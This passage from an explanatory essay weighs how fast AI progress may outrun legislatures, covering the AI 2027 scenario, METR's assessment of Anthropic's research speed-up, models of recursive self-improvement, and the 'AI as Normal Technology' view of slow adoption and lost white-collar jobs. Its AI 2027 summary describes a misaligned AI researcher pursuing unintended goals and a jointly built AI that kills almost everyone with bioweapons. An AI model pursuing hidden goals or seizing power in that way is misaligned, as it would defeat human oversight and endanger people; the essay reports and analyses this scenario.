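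Slower growth in compute would matter a great deal to a legislature. If compute only doubled each year and horizons kept the same relationship to it as between 2019 and 2025, the horizon would double about every 15 months instead of every seven. During a 36-month legislative lag, it would grow about fivefold instead of 36-fold. The real slowdown would probably be milder, because some past growth came from better algorithms, which can keep improving for a while even when compute grows slowly.

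## AI 2027 and the speed-up of AI research

Part of AI's progress comes from better algorithms, and researchers now use AI to look for them. If AI helps enough, each generation of models will speed up the development of the next, which will then help even more. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to think that AI's doubling time might keep shrinking. If it did, AI would outpace the rules that govern it by an even wider margin.

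### The scenario

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) described such a feedback loop month by month. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models above all to be good at AI research, because it expects this to win it the AI race. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which programs as well as the best engineer but works faster and can run as many copies. People still decide which experiments to run, but by August AI does that better too, and by December it surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task.

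In the scenario, governments at first speed up AI progress. In mid-2026 China's leadership starts to merge the country's AI research into one national effort. According to the forum summary *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, China later steals Agent-2, and the US government increasingly supports OpenBrain. Then OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4, their superhuman researcher, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals they never intended. A small committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

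In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, which both governments accept as a way to keep the peace. The joint AI builds a robot economy and in 2030 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down and OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4. The US government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, so it has time to build models that people can check. The United States later makes a deal with China. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a prediction and recommend neither ending.

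Legislatures hardly matter in either ending of AI 2027. A committee small enough to vote within days makes the decision, so the slowdown ending solves the problem of slow institutions partly by bypassing most of them.

### How a multiplier shortens a year of research

The pace of the story depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025, *Takeoff Forecast*). If a company's algorithms improve as much in one week with AI as they would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier excludes gains from more training compute.

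| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Time needed for a year of human-only research | Human-only research to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 10 weeks | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 15 days | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 35 hours | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | 4.4 hours | – |

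The last column gives median guesses. The first guess assumes that the superhuman coder isn't already a superhuman researcher, though the forecast gives a 15% chance that it is.

The first two milestones are four years of human research apart. That work would take 9.6 months at a constant multiplier of 5 and just under two months at 25. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, growing by the same percentage with each unit of work, it would take 4.8 months, close to the five months in the scenario. The same calculation gives 3.6 months for the next gap and 1.9 for the last. In total, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

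The guesses behind this forecast are extremely uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the second gap is 2.3 to 380 years of human work. At 380 years, crossing that gap would take almost six years instead of under four months. For the last gap, the range is 2.4 to a million years of human work. They acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

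The first multiplier is five, although Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make programming about 100 times faster. They expect research as a whole to speed up less because people would still wait for experiments to run and argue about the results. If programming took up half of a project's time and nothing else changed, making it 100 times faster would not quite double the project's speed. To make research five times faster, a company would have to reorganise its work around faster programming, for example by changing which projects it prioritises.

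### How the forecast has held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on measurable quantities at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion months later than predicted. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

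The authors got the 65% figure by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. The plain mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The authors also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they admit some of these were easy, and nobody independent did the grading.

One of AI 2027's misses is the size of the leading company's lead. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while its authors estimated the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. This matters for the scenario's endings because a company nine months ahead has time to stop and check a suspicious model, but one that is a month ahead may lose its lead by doing so. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks the story with two rivals one month behind the leader.

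The AI 2027 forecasters have since moved their dates substantially in both directions. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people across the board, though their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) moved the full automation of coding back by three to five years, largely because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing a faster trend in METR's time horizons. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave its three authors' medians as November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

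The largest change came on November 10. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress at Anthropic was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Three months before the update, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

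They reached these dates by several methods, most of which point to some time between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods use overlapping data about recent progress, much of it from Anthropic. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors in its modelling and could not determine why its earlier model had failed. It has moved its dates by years within twelve months, so it is at least responding to evidence. But the latest change was based mostly on a single assessment by METR, and the new forecast deserves no more confidence than the evidence behind that change.

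### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine its research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its findings on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

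METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence of a speed-up is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

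Some of the rise might also be a single jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a reader on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single jump would not keep adding to capability every month, as faster growth would.

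METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the total speed-up is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the figure from Lifland and colleagues. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw early signs of this.

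Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts. Seeing it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

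I still give the assessment considerable weight, because METR had access to information the public doesn't have, and its staff had not expected the result.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had expected no substantial acceleration. Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and called more than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

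The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models.

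The slower a legislature is, the more a change in the pace of AI progress matters. A capability that used to grow 64-fold during a 36-month lag would grow about 220-fold if progress sped up by a factor of 1.3, METR's lower figure, and about 260,000-fold if it sped up by a factor of 3. The uncertainty about one company's speed-up therefore changes the result by a factor of more than a thousand, and whether the speed-up will last is also uncertain.

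### When the feedback sustains itself

Even if AI doubles the pace of research, progress may not keep accelerating, because the doubling could happen only once. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement must make the next one come faster, even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute.

A simple growth equation makes the condition exact:

dA/dt = c × A^s

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, c is a constant and s is the strength of the feedback. If A doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^s, but the next doubling also has twice as far to go. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next four go as follows:

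| Feedback strength s | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

If s is below 1, the feedback loop weakens, but progress never stops. If s equals 1, growth is exponential. If s is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and at 1.5 the equation reaches infinity after 41 months. Real progress can't become infinite, so s must fall before then.

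Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break s into parts:

s = d + r × k

The first part, d, is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The second part, k × r, is the loop through AI. Here k measures how much AI's capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and r measures how much the search speeds up when AI becomes more capable. All three are elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Suppose d is 0.4, k is 0.8 and r is 0.5. Then s is 0.8 and the loop fades. If r rises to 0.9, s becomes 1.12 and the loop sustains itself.

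In this model, AI could do all the research without setting off an intelligence explosion, because s could stay below 1 if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an explosion. Kurzweil's loop between knowledge and computing power also depended on ideas not becoming harder to find too quickly.

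Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research sustains itself if each one-point rise on Epoch's index makes that research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15% to a fourfold one. Their estimate is below the threshold, but it relies on self-reports, and they found signs that the effect had been growing.

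In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how fast AI might take off, separates two conclusions that readers of METR's assessment tended to merge. In Davidson's view, the evidence that AI will soon automate AI research is strong, since AI is better at it than expected and improving faster. The evidence that progress will then keep accelerating is moderate, and it "still could go either way". This distinction seems right, because METR measured how fast Anthropic is going, while continued acceleration depends on how that speed responds to further improvement, and one year of data is weak evidence about that.

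### Limits from compute and experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing AI algorithms takes a lot of compute. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but a company has the same number of chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested.

How much extra labour speeds up AI research depends on whether it can stand in for experiments. Cotra uses a common economic formula in which research output is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental compute. With the same compute, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the output. If each idea needed a fixed number of experiments and the chips were already fully used, extra labour would add no output.

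The formula also shows how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of all progress, and compute has kept its old pace. For total progress to double, the contribution from algorithms must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. Under the square-root formula, this takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

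Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Employees' impressions of their own speed should also be treated with caution. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, experienced developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI.

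Davidson argues that the doubling is evidence against the strictest view of bottlenecks, under which extra labour should have achieved little without faster growth in compute. It doesn't rule out a milder version, in which compute starts to limit progress somewhat later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, in which case researchers couldn't find them much faster without more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of that analysis.

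Limits outside the laboratory could also slow AI's effect on the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks that slow AI progress, such as compute, from those that slow its economic effect, such as the time it takes to build factories or get permits. If both are strong, the takeoff lasts decades. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the first kind, arguing that clever researchers use compute more efficiently and that about half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might rapidly get better at the narrow job of optimising AI without improving as much at the broad range of work the economy needs. In that case, the index would rise quickly with much less effect on hospitals, courts and most firms.

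### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what would happen to institutions if AI sped up research in general. They expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

Their argument starts from the growth of research effort, which for humans is about 4% a year. By their estimate, AI companies expand the computing power for running models about 2.5-fold a year and cut the computing power each copy needs about tenfold, so the number of copies they could run grows about 25-fold a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI's contribution is small. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, its contribution far exceeds theirs within months.

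By a rough calculation, AI research effort could grow much more slowly than the trend of 25-fold a year and still be enough for a century of research in a decade, provided that research effort is what limits progress. Human research effort growing at 4% a year would increase about 50-fold over a century. Doing that century's work in a decade would take ten times as much effort at every stage, ending at about 500 times today's level. AI effort that starts equal to human effort and grows 25-fold a year would reach 625 times that level in two years.

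MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years to show what such a decade would be like. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

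If technological change sped up tenfold, people would still think, talk and learn at their old speed, and many institutions would still follow fixed timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If a legislature needed 36 months to pass a law, 30 years' worth of technical change would happen before the law took effect. Trial and error would suffer most, because a society that takes a generation to learn from a mistake would face the next few problems before it had understood the first.

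MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI can be left to solve many of the problems it creates, and they expect AI advisers to improve decisions. But they argue that some problems will arrive before any AI is capable and trustworthy enough to solve them, and that some solutions work only if adopted in advance. For example, countries and companies might agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to sign afterwards.

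The preparations that they think cannot wait include:

- spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, so that no single group controls advanced AI;
- making it more likely that responsible and accountable people run the companies and governments in charge;
- building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice, and removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using them;
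- starting work on law for new questions, such as the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space.

Several of these directly reduce how long institutions take to respond. For example, a ministry that already knows how to use AI safely can act sooner than one that must first change its procurement rules.

One objection is that research effort is often not what limits progress. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are expensive or slow, than in mathematics or computer science. If the slower fields are the ones that change daily life, institutions would face a rapid increase in new software and theorems, but new medicines and machines would arrive at closer to the usual pace. Measured progress is also still far from their scenario of a century's progress in a decade. That would require a tenfold speed-up across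 technology as a whole, while METR found a twofold speed-up in AI improvement at one company.

Early preparation also faces Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody knows yet what digital minds will be like or whether anyone will want resources from space soon, so a law written now may lock in the wrong categories. This is a stronger objection to detailed rules than to the general measures on the list, such as giving officials good tools, which would be useful even if AI progress slowed.

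The argument does not require a full explosion either. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast if AI takes over AI research, even if the feedback then fades, and doubts that society could cope. At three times the old pace, AI would change as much during the 36 months it takes to pass a law as it previously did in nine years.

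## AI as Normal Technology: slow adoption, firms and jobs

Doubling times describe what AI can do in a laboratory, but its effect on a hospital or a law firm depends on whether people there use it, and for what. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their essay *AI as Normal Technology* on this difference. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will reach people through the same slow channels as earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people can keep control of it as it spreads.

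If "AI as Normal Technology" is right, legislatures have much more time than METR's chart suggests. If AI use grows by 30% a year, it would grow 2.2-fold during a 36-month legislative lag, while METR's time horizon would grow about 330-fold at its pace since 2023.

### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its social effects into four stages. In legal work, they might look like this:

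| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find better methods | A company trains a language model that can analyse legal texts | Computing costs, herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn methods into products | A start-up builds a research tool that cites only real cases | The gap between usually right and reliably right |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use a product | Lawyers use the tool for first drafts | Habits, training, trust |
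| Diffusion | Use spreads, and firms, norms and laws change around it | Firms change their fees and courts change their procedures | Regulation, politics, coordination |

Benefits and harms arise when people use AI, so the later stages set the pace of social change. Suppose a new method takes 20 years in total: two to invent, two to turn into a product, four to win users and twelve to reshape the firms that use it. If AI made invention ten times faster, the whole process would still take 18.2 years.

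A delay alone doesn't make change gradual. If every advance reached society exactly 18 years late, the rapid progress of 2026 would arrive in 2044 at the same speed. Gradual effects also require a limit on how much change a firm or a court can absorb in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that such a limit exists, but the delay is much easier to document than the limit.

The best evidence for slow adoption in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old, largely because complex models are hard to check. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal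 tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

### Electric factories and the productivity dip

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. Factory owners saved little at first because they replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, including the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The gains came after they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the floor around the sequence of production. Workers needed more autonomy in these factories,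 so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. They could learn all this only by trial and error.

Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. IMF (2025) cites another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains came only after 1830 because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. For example, if an industry makes up 2% of an economy and raises its productivity by 10% a year, national productivity growth rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

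A new general-purpose technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm's 100 people produce 100 units of output. The firm assigns five of them to reorganise its work around AI, and output falls to 95. Two years later the reorganisation is complete, and the same 100 people produce 115 units. Statisticians record a fall and then a rise because they don't count the reorganisation as output. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve and suggests in an MIT Sloan article that AI may be in the early part of it.

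The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, since they fit both a technology that will soon raise productivity and one that never will. When the gains from electricity arrived in the 1920s, American manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast. The history of electricity therefore supports the claim of a long delay much better than the claim that institutions will then face only gentle change.

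### Why cheaper drafting may not make law cheaper

Even complete adoption might not bring the benefits people expect. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) examines American law, which many researchers consider especially open to automation. Clients want outcomes, such as a settled dispute, but AI makes outputs cheaper, such as motions and contracts. Three obstacles can keep cheaper outputs from producing the outcomes clients want.

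The first is professional regulation. American states forbid people without a licence to practise law, and it is unclear exactly how this applies to AI. Defendants in debt collection cases could use AI's help. More than 70% of them lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a checkbox form, but it asks whether the defendant wishes to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. When the nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, it went to court for protection against the licensing rules. A federal judge granted it, but an appeals court overturned the decision. A company whose chatbot gave the same help would run a similar legal risk.

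The second obstacle is competition between the parties. A lawsuit depends largely on whose lawyers do better, so when both sides get a more productive tool, neither gains an advantage. A standard economic model of contests illustrates how this can absorb the entire saving. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. If V is the value of the dispute, c the cost of a unit of work, and x and y the amounts of work the two sides do, the first side's expected gain is

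V × x / (x + y) − c × x

The first side does best when V × y / (x + y)² = c. The second side faces the same problem, so each chooses V / (4c) units of work and spends V / 4, whatever c is. In a dispute over $1 million with work at $1,000 a unit, each side buys 250 units for $250,000. If AI cuts the price to $100 a unit, each buys 2,500 units and still spends $250,000.

Litigation can cost even more. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 per side. They also note that computers should have made litigation cheaper by making documents far easier to search, but lawyers used the growing volume of digital files to demand more from their opponents or to overwhelm them with documents. In large cases, litigation costs at the biggest American companies rose from an average of $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in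 2008, or about 40% after inflation. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 pages between 1996 and 2016. Neither trend proves that digitisation raised costs, and Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on document searches is thin.

The contest model doesn't hold where there is no opponent, as with most wills, or where a court limits how much each side may file. Nor does it hold for people who now do nothing because they can't afford a lawyer. Cheap legal help could change the outcome for a debtor who would otherwise lose by default.

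The third obstacle is the limited capacity of human judges, since every debtor who responds adds to their work. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel expects AI to increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, and estimates that moving all the money for civil legal aid to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%. A court that used to receive and decide 100 cases a year would then receive at least 200 and decide at most 130. After three years, at least 210 cases would be waiting, more than a year and a half's work. Judges could use AI to work faster, but Curl and colleagues want people to keep deciding cases, which limits how much faster judges can go. They acknowledge that wanting people to decide is a value judgment.

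These obstacles can be changed, and Arizona and Utah have already tried to remove some of them by letting businesses that are not owned by lawyers offer legal services. In Arizona, the number of authorised providers grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah had the same technology available, but lawyers and business groups petitioned its supreme court to limit the experiment. The court tightened the entry requirements when the state had received only 20 complaints in total, and the number of providers there fell from 39 to 11.

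### How many people use AI, and how much

People who think AI is spreading slowly and people who think it is spreading fast often both cite correct numbers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in human history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. In August 2024, less than two years after that launch, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years.

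Most of those people used it rarely. The survey behind the 40% figure estimated that generative AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of this range imply that people are 25% more productive in the hours when they use AI. At that rate, AI would have to assist with 40% of all work hours to raise productivity by 10%.

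Counting hours of use also changes the comparison with the personal computer. If one worker in five had a computer in the early 1980s and used it for a fifth of the day, computers took up 4% of work hours, more than the highest estimate for AI in 2024. People who paid thousands of dollars for a computer had a reason to use it, whereas anyone can try a free chatbot once and never use it again.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) distinguishes between having access to a technology and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

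Two of the guide's examples of slow adoption are weaker than they look. The guide argues that ChatGPT's growth slowed after its first two months, since it only doubled over the next year, to 200 million users. But OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, shortly before the guide appeared, so growth had picked up again. The low use of reasoning models had lasted a year, but a single product change was enough to raise it. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, as the guide itself reports.

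More recent figures still suggest a wide gap between having AI and benefiting from it. A follow-up to the 2024 survey, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in November 2025, found that more than half of American adults used generative AI, which assisted with 5% to 6% of work hours. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026) reports that almost 90% of companies use AI but only 6% see results, and blames the way companies are organised. Such percentages depend heavily on definitions, since a company may count as a user if one department subscribes to a chatbot. *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (Lambert, 2026) found that AI still played a tiny role in daily life in September 2026. Lambert thinks that AI has given most people few tangible new goods, and that society also resists change more than it once did.

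AI use seems to be growing several times faster than electricity's early effects would suggest, but from a low base. If AI assists with 6% of work hours and raises output in those hours by 25%, productivity is about 1.5% higher than it would be without AI. Spread over three years, that adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which economists could easily miss among the ordinary fluctuations in the data.

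### The missing white-collar jobs

A modest gain in productivity could still put many people out of work or keep them from being hired. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. Their report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. According to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

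Six months earlier, Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had sided with Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs. In a reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they summarise the argument that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. But unemployment can stay low while office jobs disappear if other sectors hire as many people as they did in these years. The claim about vulnerable occupations is harder to reconcile with the November report, and the comparison depends largely on which occupations one counts.

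The 1.5 million figure also assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old rate. Only 700,000 of those jobs existed in April 2023 and have since gone. The rest are jobs that continued growth would have added, and growth might have slowed even without AI. Companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and the Federal Reserve then raised interest rates from near zero to more than 5%, which hit technology and finance hard. The fall also began in April 2023, one month after the release of GPT-4, when very few firms could have reorganised their work around AI.

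By 2025 AI was saving enough time to account for all the missing jobs, provided that employers used the savings to hire fewer people. They might equally have produced more with the same staff. About 160 million people work in the United States, so the 2024 estimate of a 0.125% to 0.875% productivity gain is equivalent to the work of 200,000 to 1.4 million people, and a 1.5% gain is equivalent to the work of 2.4 million. AI is therefore a credible cause of part of the gap in 2025 and 2026, but a poor explanation for how the gap began.

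Knowing which workers are missing from employment would help more than knowing the total. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared payroll records across occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had not lost ground. The pattern held when they compared workers within the same firms, so trouble at particular companies cannot explain it. It also matches the finding that the jobs were lost through reduced hiring. But software development is highly exposed to AI and is also one of the fields that had hired too many people, so the two influences are difficult to separate completely.

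Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to change, with more and more work consisting of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, much as factory workers now run machines that replaced manual labour. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan goes further and expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely enough. People would keep the work that lacks a clear specification, including deciding what to do next. Young professionals have traditionally started with well-specified tasks, so entry-level hiring could fall sharply under this view. Curl and colleagues warn that AI may give junior lawyers fewer chances to gain the experience that their later judgment depends on.

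### Could AI remove the obstacles to its own use?

The main reason to doubt the historical comparison with electric motors is that future AI agents might be able to redesign the organisations that adopt them, which a motor could not do for a factory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the argument that very capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. A firm that hires such an agent might need to change little more than it does when it hires a remote contractor. New firms could also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from firms that reorganise too slowly.

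METR found that AI agents perform like newly hired contractors rather than employees who know the code, which suggests how much learning on the job would matter. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so each may have to teach its AI separately. An agent that could pick up such knowledge in a week by watching people work would remove one of the strongest barriers in their account. Other barriers would remain, such as licensing rules for lawyers and the pace at which courts hear cases.

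A related dispute concerns the first stage. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with the essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress needs feedback from real use at every step. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. Programming and mathematics need much less feedback from real use, since a computer can check many of the answers. Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 therefore fits the scenario better than the essay, at least on well-specified tasks.

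Narayanan and Kapoor have given more weight over time to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually and spent little time on the subject. In a guide published five months later, they argued that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because limits outside the laboratory would remain, but conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement.

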